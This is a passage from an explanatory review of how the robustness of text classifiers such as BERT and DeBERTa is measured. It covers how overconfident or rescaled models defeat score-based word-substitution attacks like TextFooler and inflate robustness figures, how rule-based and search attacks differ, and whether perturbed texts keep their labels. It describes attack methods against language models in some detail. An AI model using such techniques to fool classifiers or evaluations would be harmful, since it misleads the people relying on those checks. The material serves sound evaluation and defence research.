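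In the invented example, a temperature of 0.01 pushes both the original probability of 0.94 and the 0.66 for "affecting" so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1. Masking any word also leaves the probability at 1, so every word has an importance of zero and the program can't rank them. TextFooler makes a replacement only if it flips the label or lowers the probability, so it leaves "moving" in place. Suppose "crafty" on its own would have lowered the unscaled probability only to 0.85, which doesn't flip the label. The search then fails and the sentence counts as robust, although the model still labels "A crafty and affecting film" negative. The program can still easily find single edits that flip the label, but it can no longer find flips that require several smaller changes.

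To check whether the word rankings deteriorate, Raina and colleagues compared the unchanged model's ranking with the overconfident model's, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. They attribute this to a noisy signal, since the overconfident model's confidence can barely vary. For TextFooler, the noise most likely comes from rounding, because with two categories and exact arithmetic, dividing the logits by a constant shrinks the drops in probability but can't change their order.

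Rounding would also explain why underconfidence has a milder effect. The underconfident model's average confidence was 50.00007%. Single precision, a common number format for such models, can represent only about a dozen distinct values between 50% and that figure, so the search has a coarse signal rather than none.

Overconfidence also raised accuracy under TextFooler for other models, from 17.0% to 53.6% for RoBERTa and from 21.0% to 45.8% for BERT. On AG's News, which has four categories, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 31.6% to 84.8% when the model was overconfident and to 59.2% when it was underconfident. On a set of tweets with six emotion categories, overconfidence raised DeBERTa's accuracy only from 5.8% to 16.6%.

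A rule-based evaluation that counts labels would have given the original and rescaled models identical average and worst-case estimates, because its perturbed texts don't depend on the model's scores and both models label each text the same way. Random edits miss failures that a working search finds, but a model can't improve its rule-based result just by becoming more confident.

This holds as long as the classifier picks the category with the highest score, which for two categories means a threshold of 0.5. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that detect malicious instructions hidden in text, rescaling a fine-tuned DeBERTa cut its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.0114 to 0.0052 without changing its decisions at the 0.5 threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, a new temperature can change labels unless the evaluator moves the threshold to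 match.

### Some training methods cause the same problem by accident

Few developers would set an extreme temperature on purpose, but training can make a model just as overconfident. Raina and colleagues first noticed this with adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed inputs to make it more robust. Models trained with one such method, DDi-AT, were almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction.

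They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, a step that rescales every training update to the same length. It raised DDi-AT's average confidence on the original texts from 97.0% to 99.97%. Adding gradient normalisation to ordinary training had the same effect. The table compares PGD, which perturbs the model's internal representation of the words, with ordinary training. It gives percentage accuracy under TextFooler, and the last column shows the accuracy that remained after the researchers corrected the model's confidence.

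| Training | Without normalisation | With normalisation | With normalisation, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82 | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| PGD | 19.92 | 58.02 | 17.73 |

After calibration, the normalised PGD model is no better than the ordinarily trained one. Its uncalibrated score of 58.02%, compared with 17.82% for ordinary training, would make it look as if adversarial training had more than tripled the model's robustness. Calibration also lowered DDi-AT's score, from 56.54% to 18.36%.

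Adversarial training does not in itself cause the problem. For the five methods that Raina and colleagues ran without normalisation, including ordinary training, calibration changed accuracy under TextFooler by at most 0.03 points, so the modest gains of those methods were real. For example, adding DeepWordBug's altered texts to the training data raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 37.4%, and under TextFooler from 17.8% to 22.4%.

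An uncorrected evaluation can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Raina and colleagues tried several settings of DDi-AT, which differed in how thoroughly training searched for harmful perturbations. Before calibration, the least thorough setting scored 61.1% under PWWS and the most thorough scored 31.7%. After calibration, they scored 23.1% and 29.9%, so the most thorough setting was the better of the two.

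Using a high temperature during training, rather than after it, really did improve robustness. When Raina and colleagues divided the logits by 200 throughout training, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, measured after calibration, while accuracy on the original texts fell by one point to 87.6%. In their explanation, the model compensates by pushing the logits of different categories further apart, so an edit has to shift them more to change the label.

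*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) extends the idea with TTSO++, a defence that adjusts the temperature for each input according to how uncertain the model is, and tests it with TextFooler. The result of such a test is hard to interpret without knowing what temperature the model used during the search. If the temperature still varies between inputs during the search, an evaluator can't undo the effect by dividing all the logits by a single number.

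### Correcting the confidence before the search

Raina and colleagues propose two corrections. Both run the search on a rescaled copy of the model, then test the original model on the texts the search finds. This works because the copy and the original give every text the same label.

The simpler correction is ordinary temperature calibration. The evaluator takes a set of labelled texts that aren't part of the test and chooses the temperature that makes the correct labels most probable:

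$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log p_{y_i}(x_i; T)$$

The sum grows quickly when a model is confident and wrong, so minimising it lowers an overconfident model's confidence to a moderate level. For the overconfident DeBERTa, this lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 54.35% to 17.82%, the same as for the unchanged model. Accuracy also fell from 59.29% to 20.45% under PWWS and from 65.60% to 21.64% under DeepWordBug.

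The same correction did not help the underconfident model. Accuracy under DeepWordBug went from 32.18% to 31.52%, and average confidence stayed at 50.00004%, so the model remained uncalibrated. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is harder to find for this model because it lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. The starting confidence probably made the search harder still. That close to 50%, the two logits differ by only a few millionths, so small changes in temperature have almost no effect on the sum, and a method that follows the slope barely changes the temperature. An evaluator should therefore check that confidence has changed after calibration.

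The second correction is to use the temperature at which the attack works best. Accuracy under attack is high at both extremes of temperature and lowest in between, so a one-dimensional search can find the minimum. Raina and colleagues ran this search with DeepWordBug on texts outside the test set, and the resulting temperature also worked for the other three attacks. For the underconfident model, accuracy under TextFooler returned to 17.82%, and under DeepWordBug it fell to 21.98%. The drawback is the extra computation, since the evaluator must run a complete attack for each temperature tried. Raina and colleagues recommend ordinary calibration as the minimum for any robustness evaluation.

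Two other corrections worked less well. Platt scaling, a calibration method with more adjustable parameters, gave unstable results and sometimes made the model look even more robust. The other correction tested the DDi-AT model on texts that had fooled the ordinary model. Accuracy under TextFooler fell only from 56.5% to 52.5%, far above the 18.4% measured after calibration. Texts that fool one model often don't fool another, so passing this test can't establish that a model is robust.

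These experiments covered only BERT-type models, and Raina and colleagues leave open how far the effect extends to large language models. Those models do seem to meet the conditions for it. Obadinma and Zhu found that the confidence language models state in their replies was generally poorly calibrated even before any attack, and that Llama-3-70B tended to be overconfident. Stated confidence differs from the probabilities a model computes internally, but a search that relies on either can fail if the number hardly varies.

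### Searching with labels only

A label-only search can check the results of a score-based one because it doesn't use confidence. Many label-only searches replace words at random until the label flips, then restore the original words or find better replacements wherever the label stays wrong. Changing the temperature doesn't affect this process because it leaves every label the same. If a label-only search finds many more failures than a score-based one with the same budget and permitted edits, the evaluator should suspect that the scores are misleading.

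The comparison by Guo and colleagues shows that both conditions matter. They ran TextFooler and five label-only methods against BERT with three query budgets per dataset. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, for the smallest and largest budgets.

| Texts | Queries per text | TextFooler | Label-only methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 50 / 150 | 13.7 / 73.2 | 90.7 / 94.6 |
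| News (AG's News) | 100 / 300 | 16.1 / 55.9 | 78.0 / 87.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 200 / 600 | 32.2 / 80.1 | 97.1 / 99.6 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 400 / 1,000 | 40.3 / 75.0 | 87.3 / 93.3 |

The label-only methods succeed more often than TextFooler, despite having less information, because the comparison lets their random first step replace as many words as necessary. All five methods share this step and differ only in how they improve the text afterwards, so they have the same success rate. On news texts with the smallest budget, they ended up changing between 14% and 39% of the words on average, compared with 6% for TextFooler's successes, and some of the altered texts may no longer deserve their original labels. The table therefore isn't evidence that BERT's scores misled TextFooler.

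In an earlier experiment with stricter limits on edits, *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words, and allowed every method 2,000 queries per text. Against BERT, its label-only search succeeded on 63.2% of news texts, while the better of two score-based searches succeeded on 45.8%. On short film reviews, the better score-based search was slightly ahead, at 74.4% to 73.1%. Both score-based searches maintain a population of candidate texts and need many queries. On long film reviews, their success rates rose quickly as the budget grew beyond 2,000, but stayed below that of the label-only search. The comparison doesn't include TextFooler, so it gives little evidence of how the best score-based search would have done within the same limits.

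Label-only searches can also miss failures, and they miss different ones. Chen, Xiao and Liang compared seven of them on two versions of Qwen2.5, one fine-tuned for the task and one working from instructions alone. They allowed 1,000 queries per text, changes to at most 10% of the words, and only small changes in meaning by an automatic measure. These are the attack success rates on SST-2, in percent, for two of the seven searches and for a chain of three:

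| Search | Instructions alone | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 47.2 | 22.9 |
| HQA-Attack | 18.5 | 37.5 |
| Chain of three searches | 48.7 | 42.0 |

An evaluator who used only LimeAttack would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model much more robust, while one who used only HQA-Attack would conclude the opposite. The chain runs three searches in turn on each text, within the same total budget, and stops at the first acceptable flip. With the chain, the measured robustness of the original and fine-tuned models differs much less. An evaluator can likewise combine a label-only search with a score-based one and count a text as robust only if neither finds a failure. This gives a tighter upper bound on robustness than either search alone.

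## Why do the two settings give different results for the same model?

In the RobTest experiments, Chen and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base on film reviews with attacker-style typos, and the setting in which it looked weaker depended on the estimate. By the average estimate, it scored 82.7 with fixed rules and 63.8 with the score-based search. The lower score with the search is expected, because a search that uses the model's confidence scores should find failures more easily than a program that edits words at random. But by the worst-case estimate, the model scored lower with the rules, at 21.4 compared with 49.8 for the search.

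These are final scores, which combine the results at seven perturbation degrees from 0.05 to 0.6. The result at 0.05 gets half of the weight and the result at 0.1 gets a quarter, so the final scores mostly reflect performance under small changes.

### How consistent the reversal is

The table gives RoBERTa-base's final scores for four kinds of change on the three datasets.

| Dataset | Kind of change | Average, rules | Average, search | Worst case, rules | Worst case, search |
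|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Typo (attacker) | 82.7 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 49.8 |
| SST-2 | Synonym | 85.3 | 84.2 | 29.3 | 80.1 |
| SST-2 | Inflection | 93.9 | 93.5 | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| SST-2 | Distraction | 92.1 | 72.6 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| AG's News | Typo (attacker) | 83.8 | 69.3 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| AG's News | Synonym | 88.6 | 93.1 | 53.9 | 91.0 |
| AG's News | Inflection | 94.0 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 91.6 |
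| AG's News | Distraction | 91.6 | 88.6 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| Jigsaw | Typo (attacker) | 84.0 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 64.0 |
| Jigsaw | Synonym | 86.3 | 83.3 | 59.6 | 81.7 |
| Jigsaw | Inflection | 89.5 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| Jigsaw | Distraction | 89.4 | 80.7 | 82.8 | 55.8 |

The two settings can be compared in 60 cases, which cover both sizes of RoBERTa, all three datasets and every kind of change with results in both. The search gives the lower average in 57 of them, and the rules give the lower worst case in 55. All five exceptions for the worst case involve distraction. Two of the three exceptions for the average involve synonyms on AG's News. The third is a difference of 0.4 points for inflection, which hardly affects the models in either setting.

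The size of the gap varies more than its direction. For RoBERTa-base, the search lowers the average over the ten kinds of change by about 11 points on SST-2, 7 on Jigsaw and 6 on AG's News.

Some of the published figures can't be right as they stand. On AG's News, when the search replaced words with others that fit the context, RoBERTa-base has a worst-case score of 90.6 and an average of 89.1. A worst-case score can't exceed the average on the same versions, so either the two numbers come from different versions or one is wrong. The AG's News results for changes in syntax also repeat the SST-2 results, shifted by one perturbation degree. These problems don't affect the overall pattern, which is just as clear on SST-2, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences in the AG's News figures.

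The choice of setting affects how robust a model appears much more than it affects which model appears more robust. On SST-2, RoBERTa-large scores higher than RoBERTa-base in both settings and by both estimates. On Jigsaw, the worst-case scores rank the models differently in the two settings for four of the ten kinds, but none of those gaps exceeds 3 points, which is small for a sample of 1,000 texts. However, comparing two sizes of one model is a weak test, because models with different designs could depend on different words.

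### An example with two texts

Chen and colleagues suggest that the rules probably find the lower worst case because the search changes only certain important words, so it can reach fewer edits. An invented example shows how this can produce both halves of the pattern. Two texts each have ten possible perturbed versions. For each text, four versions change the word that the search ranks as most important, and six change other words. The rules test all ten, while the search tests only those four.

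| Text | Failures among the four versions on the top-ranked word | Failures among the other six | Share correct, rules | Share correct, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 7/10 | 2/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 9/10 | 4/4 |

With rules, the average estimate is (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 80%, and the worst-case estimate is 0% because each text has at least one failure. With the search, the average is (0.5 + 1.0) / 2 = 75% and the worst case is 50%. The search has the lower average because failures are more common on the top-ranked words (two in eight versions, compared with two in twelve for other words). Its worst-case estimate is higher because the search never changes the word that causes the only failure in text 2.

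If the search tests a subset of the versions that the rules test, every failure it finds is also a failure under the rules, so its worst-case estimate can't be lower than theirs. Its average can be higher or lower, depending on whether failures are more or less common in the subset than in the remaining versions.

An ordinary attack such as TextFooler would move on to the next word in text 2 and might well find the failure. RobTest fixes the perturbation degree in advance, so if the degree allows one changed word, the search changes only the top-ranked word. Its results therefore don't show that random edits would beat an attack that can go on to change more words.

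### The worst case depends on the number of draws

In practice, rule-based evaluation tests a random sample of the possible versions of each text, so its worst-case estimate falls as the number of draws rises. If 2% of versions cause a failure, the probability of finding no failures is 0.82 with 10 independent draws and 0.13 with 100. Taking the worst case over many draws is therefore a search for failures that uses no information about where to look.

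RobTest's figures imply that the number of versions generated per text determines which setting gives the lower worst-case estimate. At a degree of 0.05, RoBERTa-base's average estimate for attacker-style typos on SST-2 is 90.1% with rules and 71.7% with the search. With one version per text, the expected worst-case estimates would be the same as these averages, so the search would give the lower estimate on both measures. With the 100 or more versions that Chen and colleagues generated, the worst-case estimates are 35.5% with rules and 66.3% with the search. The order therefore changes somewhere between one version and 100, and the finding that rules give the lower worst case is true of RobTest at the number of versions used there. THUNLP's code lets the user set that number, so an evaluator could easily locate the change by running both settings with 1, 10 and 100 versions.

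The same figures show that real failures are much more concentrated than in the 2% example. Random typos at this degree make the model fail 9.9% of the time. If every text had that chance of failure on each draw, almost none would survive 100 draws, since $0.901^{100}$ is about 0.00003, but 35.5% did. Some texts must have many failing versions and others few or none, so the worst-case estimate falls more slowly than the simple formula predicts and may level off well above zero.

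If a search and a set of rules use different numbers of queries, the difference in their results mostly reflects the query counts, so a fair comparison also has to include the queries that the search makes before its first edit. Suppose the classifier mislabels 20% of the versions that a search tries and 2% of random versions. The probability that it labels five versions from the search correctly is $0.8^5$, or 0.33, and it takes about 55 random versions to reach the same figure. For a text of 20 words, the search needs 26 queries: one for the original, 20 to rank the words and five for the edits. This is about half as many as random drawing needs. For a text of 100 words, the search needs 106 queries, about twice as many as random drawing.

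*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, describes how claims of robustness in machine learning repeatedly fail under stronger attacks. RobTest's results make it harder to say which attack is stronger, because a method that does more damage per edit can still defeat fewer texts.

### Does a narrow search explain the gap?

If Chen and colleagues are right, the versions that the search produces for a given text should be much alike, since they all change the same few words. One check is to divide the share of versions that fail by the share of texts with at least one failure, which gives the proportion of versions that fail within an affected text. For attacker-style typos on SST-2 at a degree of 0.05, this is 9.9 / 64.5, or 15%, with rules, and 28.3 / 33.7, or 84%, with the search. For synonyms it is 17% with rules and 92% with the search. When the search breaks a text,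 most of the versions it tries fail, as one would expect if they were near-copies of each other. A hundred such versions would be equivalent to far fewer than a hundred independent draws, which supports the explanation.

The distraction results also fit this explanation. Appending a sentence leaves all the original words in place, so there is no obvious way for a ranking of those words to limit the search. Distraction is the only kind of change for which the search usually gives both the lower worst case and the lower average.

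The results for synonyms are harder to explain. As the perturbation degree rises, the search has to change more words, so the search's disadvantage should shrink. The table shows the percentage of SST-2 texts for which RoBERTa-base classified every version correctly.

| Degree | Typos, rules | Typos, search | Synonyms, rules | Synonyms, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35.5 | 66.3 | 41.2 | 84.4 |
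| 0.1 | 13.5 | 45.0 | 23.9 | 79.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 29.7 | 13.6 | 77.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 69.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 63.1 |

The gap closes for typos, as it must once both numbers approach zero, but for synonyms it is wider at a degree of 0.6 than at 0.05. A search that replaced 60% of the words, starting with the most important, would be unlikely to leave 63% of the reviews intact when random replacement leaves 7%. The average estimates for synonyms are just as odd, because the search gives a higher average than the rules from a degree of 0.2 upwards. This doesn't show in the final score, which gives most of its weight to the two lowest degrees.

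A likely reason is that many important words have few listed synonyms, or only harmless ones. Masking a word measures how much the model relies on it, not how much damage the available replacements can do. A typo rule can damage any word, so it avoids this problem. If this explanation is right, the search is narrow in the synonym tests partly because it runs out of useful edits, and the nominal degree overstates how much it changed.

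Research on search methods provides an independent but indirect test. Yoo and colleagues compared the ranked search with a greedy search that doesn't rank the words in advance. At each step, the greedy search tries every permitted replacement for every word and keeps the most damaging one. Against BERT on short film reviews, with replacements from HowNet, the greedy search succeeded on 78.6% of texts and the ranked search on 53.6%. The greedy search used 214 queries per successful attack, compared with 58 for the ranked search. With the other two sources of replacements, its success rate was only 3 to 4 percentage points higher.

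Part of the 25-point gap may also come from how the two searches handle a word with no permitted replacement. In the procedure that Yoo and colleagues print, the ranked search stops when it reaches such a word, while the greedy search continues with the remaining words.

Their figures on how many words each method changed are closer to RobTest's situation, where the degree is fixed. On Yelp reviews that every method flipped, again with HowNet, the greedy search changed an average of 2.5% of the words, the ranked search 4.7%, and a random-order search 7.5%. Ranking therefore picks better words than random order does, but it often misses the best ones. If an evaluator allowed only 3% of the words to change, the ranked search would fail on many reviews that the greedy search could flip.

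Yoo and colleagues also found that, on both sets of reviews, ranked searches had relatively high success rates after a few queries, but the slower searches that consider every word overtook them as the query budget grew. At the smallest budgets, even random order beat ranking by masking or deletion, because it uses no queries to rank words. These methods show the same trade-off between choosing edits well and covering many of them, although none is a rule-based setting, since all of them use the model's scores to choose replacements.

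### Testing every single-word change

Testing every possible change avoids both sampling and searching. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) did this for one-word changes in *Single Word Change is All You Need*. They took about 1,000 training texts from each of two datasets, AG's News and MR (film reviews), and kept those that a BERT classifier labelled correctly. They then put every word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 into every position of each remaining text. This took one graphics processor 197 hours for the news texts and 115 hours for the film reviews.

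Let $A_{i,w}$ be 1 if putting word $w$ somewhere in text $i$ makes the model's label wrong, and 0 if no position does. With $N$ texts and a vocabulary $V$, Xu and colleagues define two measures:

$$\kappa(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} A_{i,w} \qquad\qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w)$$

The first, $\kappa(w)$, is the share of texts that the word $w$ can flip. The second, $\rho$, is the share of all text-word pairs in which the word can't flip the text. $\rho$ mixes the two kinds of estimate, because it takes the worst case over positions and then averages over words and texts.

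For BERT, $\rho$ was 90.9% on the news texts and 83.8% on the film reviews, so on average about 2,700 of the 30,000 words could flip a news text and about 4,900 could flip a review. Xu and colleagues also built an attack that replaces one word with one of the 50 words that flip the most texts. On test data, it succeeded on 82.7% of the news texts and 93.5% of the reviews, even though replacements counted only if they scored as close in meaning to the original on an automatic measure.

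The same classifier therefore resists 91% of word choices, yet a one-word attack succeeds on 83% of texts. These results are consistent because an attacker needs only one word that works in each text. If every text had 3,000 words that could flip it, $\rho$ would be 90% and no text would be safe. The gap between the average and the worst case exists even when an evaluator tests every possible change, so better sampling or a better search can't remove it.

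The exhaustive results also show how much a guided search misses. Xu and colleagues' faster method uses gradients to predict the effect of every word in every position, tests the most promising combinations, and stops after a long run of failures. It gave a $\rho$ of 91.5% for the news texts and 86.4% for the reviews. If these figures cover the same texts as the exact ones, the method missed about 7% of the pairs that flip for the news texts and 16% for the reviews. This loss is small compared with the gaps in RobTest's worst-case scores. A search can use information from the model without being narrow, as long as it keeps testing beyond the top-ranked words.

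Because $\rho$ ignores meaning and fluency, it counts a flip even when the new word turns praise into criticism. Its absolute level says little about harmless rewordings, and it is more useful for comparing versions of a model. Xu and colleagues retrained two classifiers, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, in three ways on four datasets. In 18 of the 24 cases, $\rho$ on test texts (estimated with the faster method) and the attack success rate agreed on whether retraining had made the model more robust. These are two of the six cases in which they disagreed, in percent:

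| Classifier, on film reviews | Training | ρ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 77.2 | 93.5 |
| BERT | A2T | 76.2 | 69.3 |
| DistilBERT | Ordinary | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| DistilBERT | Random word replacements | 78.1 | 92.2 |

A2T is a form of adversarial training that uses a gradient-based attack. It greatly reduced the attack's success against BERT, while $\rho$ fell slightly. Both results are plausible if the training protected BERT against the few replacements the attack can use, but not against the thousands of unrelated words that also count towards $\rho$.

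Training DistilBERT on random replacements had the opposite effect, improving $\rho$ but also greatly raising the attack success rate. Random training could well leave only a few of the words that flip a text, which would raise $\rho$ without stopping the attack. That doesn't explain why the attack succeeded more often after this training. The attack may have missed many failures in the ordinary DistilBERT, where its success rate was 73.2%, the lowest for any classifier with ordinary training in these experiments.

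### Larger language models

All of these comparisons use small models from 2018 and 2019 or the older LSTM. Among the studies of newer language models, those by Zhao and colleagues and by Ganesh and colleagues used only fixed rules, and the one by Chen, Xiao and Liang used only searches, so they can't show whether RobTest's reversal also occurs in these models. The arithmetic of subsets and draws applies to any classifier, but models could differ in how strongly their failures cluster on the words they rank as important.

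Computing time also matters. Testing every one-word change took 12 minutes per news text with BERT, which rules out exhaustive testing for a model thousands of times larger. Even testing 100 versions per text takes a lot of computation. If an evaluator draws only one version per text, as Ganesh and colleagues did, and compares the result with a search, the model would probably look weaker under the search by both estimates.

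## Do the perturbed texts still deserve their original labels?

Every measure so far treats a changed label as an error, which is right only if the text still deserves its original label. Chen and colleagues give the example of a film review that begins "I love the way that it took chances". After BERT-Attack changed "love" to "hate" and altered a few other words, the classifier's label switched from positive to negative. The new label was correct, but an attack success rate counts it as a failure.

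Chen and colleagues call a perturbed text valid if it keeps both the original label and the meaning of the words that determine that label. This definition does not require the text as a whole to keep its meaning. In *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024) describe a propaganda detector that changed its answer to "no propaganda" when "Given" replaced "Despite" in a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left". The edit alters the logic of the sentence but leaves the loaded phrase in place, so the sentence arguably still deserves the propaganda label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine the opposite case, a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

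### What annotators made of RobTest's texts

Chen and colleagues first asked annotators to check the output of three representative attack methods. The annotators judged that only 25.5% of the texts from an attack that substitutes words to fit the context were valid, compared with 20.0% from a synonym attack and 31.5% from a typo attack.

They then checked RobTest's own types of perturbation. Three annotators voted on each text, and each share in the table is based on 50 texts that had fooled the model.

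| Kind of change | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo (attacker) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Typo (ordinary user) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Glyph (attacker) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Synonym | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Contextual | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Inflection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Syntax | – | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
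| Distraction | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Validity stayed at 0.98 or above throughout for phonetic changes and for glyph changes that imitate ordinary users. It mostly falls as the degree of perturbation rises, but the kind of change matters at least as much. Changing the grammatical form of 80% of the words reduced validity far less than replacing 5% of them with listed synonyms. With 50 texts per cell, the 0.44 for synonyms is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, but it is still far below the figure for grammatical changes.

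### One attack, judged by three standards

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 adults to label short English reviews as positive or negative. Some reviews were originals, and others had been altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks and had fooled a DistilBERT classifier. Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals. Because they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, the edits account for about 17 points of the 28% error rate that the paper emphasises. Accuracy varied widely between attacks. It was 55.4% for BAE, barely above guessing, and 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly different from the originals.

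Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that TextFooler's changes preserved the original meaning. The average was 3.28, closer to "not sure" than to "agree".

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, applied a stricter test. They showed crowd workers one replaced word at a time, in a short stretch of context, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree". Hauser and colleagues count an altered text as valid only if every replacement in it is valid, and estimate the share of such texts as

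$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that replace $i$ words, and $q$ is the share of replacements that are valid. With $q = 0.24$, a text has a 24% chance of being valid after one replacement, 5.8% after two, and 1.4% after three. The estimate is about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE.

The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think the true share is lower than the formula gives, because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. But good replacements may cluster in the same texts, which would raise the share. If every text had the same number of replacements, and those in each text were either all good or all bad, the share would be 24%.

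About 86% of TextFooler's texts are therefore valid if people only have to recognise the label, but only about 4% are valid if every replacement has to preserve the meaning. Chen and colleagues' definition falls between these standards. A review that is still negative, but for a different reason, passes a label check, while a text can fail Hauser and colleagues' check because of a word unrelated to its sentiment.

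*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimates a "real" attack success rate, which counts only flips whose texts people accept as having the same meaning. The result therefore depends on the standard for acceptance. Hauser and colleagues measured a success rate of 90.5% for TextFooler against BERT on Yelp reviews. If people accept 86% of the altered texts, the real rate is 78%, but if they accept only 4%, it is less than 4%. This adjustment tends to understate the danger, because a search that stops at an invalid flip might have found a valid one if it had continued.

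Human ratings need a baseline because people also misread 11% of the original texts. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), raters gave pairs of identical film reviews an average similarity of only 4.13 out of 5. Text length may also affect how often people still give the original label. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports that people correctly labelled 94% of altered IMDB reviews, using an attack that draws its replacement words from the same source as PWWS. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 74.8% for PWWS itself, on texts of at most 50 words. A long review usually contains other clues to its sentiment, so a few bad replacements are less likely to change its label.

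### Success rates under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues also changed the TextFooler attack. Based on human ratings, they raised the minimum similarity in its automatic checks from 0.5 to 0.90 for words and to 0.98 for sentences, and they added a grammar checker. The table gives the success rates against BERT in percent.

| Dataset | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0 | 13.9 |
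| Yelp (reviews of services) | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI (inference between sentences) | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 95.1 | 14.8 |

People's average rating of meaning preservation rose from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on the short film reviews. The word limit had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%.

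Some of the lost flips may still have been valid. Hauser and colleagues point out that their workers accepted many replacements that fall below Morris and colleagues' thresholds, so the stricter attack also misses some harmless edits that change BERT's prediction. Its success rates are therefore better read as low estimates.

Hauser and colleagues also found that the version of TextFooler they ran compared each edited text with the previous version instead of the original, so the meaning could drift further with every replacement. When they kept the same similarity thresholds but compared each edit with the original, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences reduced it further, to 7.5% on AG's News and 11.1% on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on the original Yelp reviews was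 97.3%, so its accuracy under attack would be about 9%, 49% or 87%, depending only on how the attack checks meaning.

*PromptRobust* (2023) perturbs the instructions given to language models. After the researchers tuned the limits on each attack, five volunteers judged at least 85% of a sample of the perturbed instructions acceptable. That figure may not hold for film reviews, where one word can decide the label.

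### Why automatic filters let bad edits through

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines 26,600 word replacements that PWWS made in attacks on a BERT news classifier. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which lists them separately for each sense of a word, but it ignores which sense the original text uses. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a valid replacement for "recommend", but "urge" belongs to a different sense. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% came from another sense.

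The usual filters don't reliably catch such errors. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per text and compared the sentence embeddings before and after. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even random common words mostly left it above 0.80, and many attacks set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Word similarity is better at separating correct synonyms from opposites, where it scored 0.980 on a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.627 at separating them from synonyms for the wrong sense of the word. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, a popular grammar checker reported an average of 0.97 errors.

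Filters can also reject good texts. Some use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Chen and colleagues note that misspellings such as "chancs" and "takke" could make a filter remove a review that any reader would understand. They sorted perturbed texts into five levels by grammar errors, sentence similarity, perplexity or perturbation degree, and compared the levels with human judgments of validity. Perturbation degree matched the judgments best, and the other three measures gave inconsistent results.

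Hauser and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were much more likely to accept replacements with high word or sentence similarity. The two findings are compatible because Hauser and colleagues studied only word replacements, while Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of change. A similarity threshold that works for synonyms may therefore reject harmless typos.

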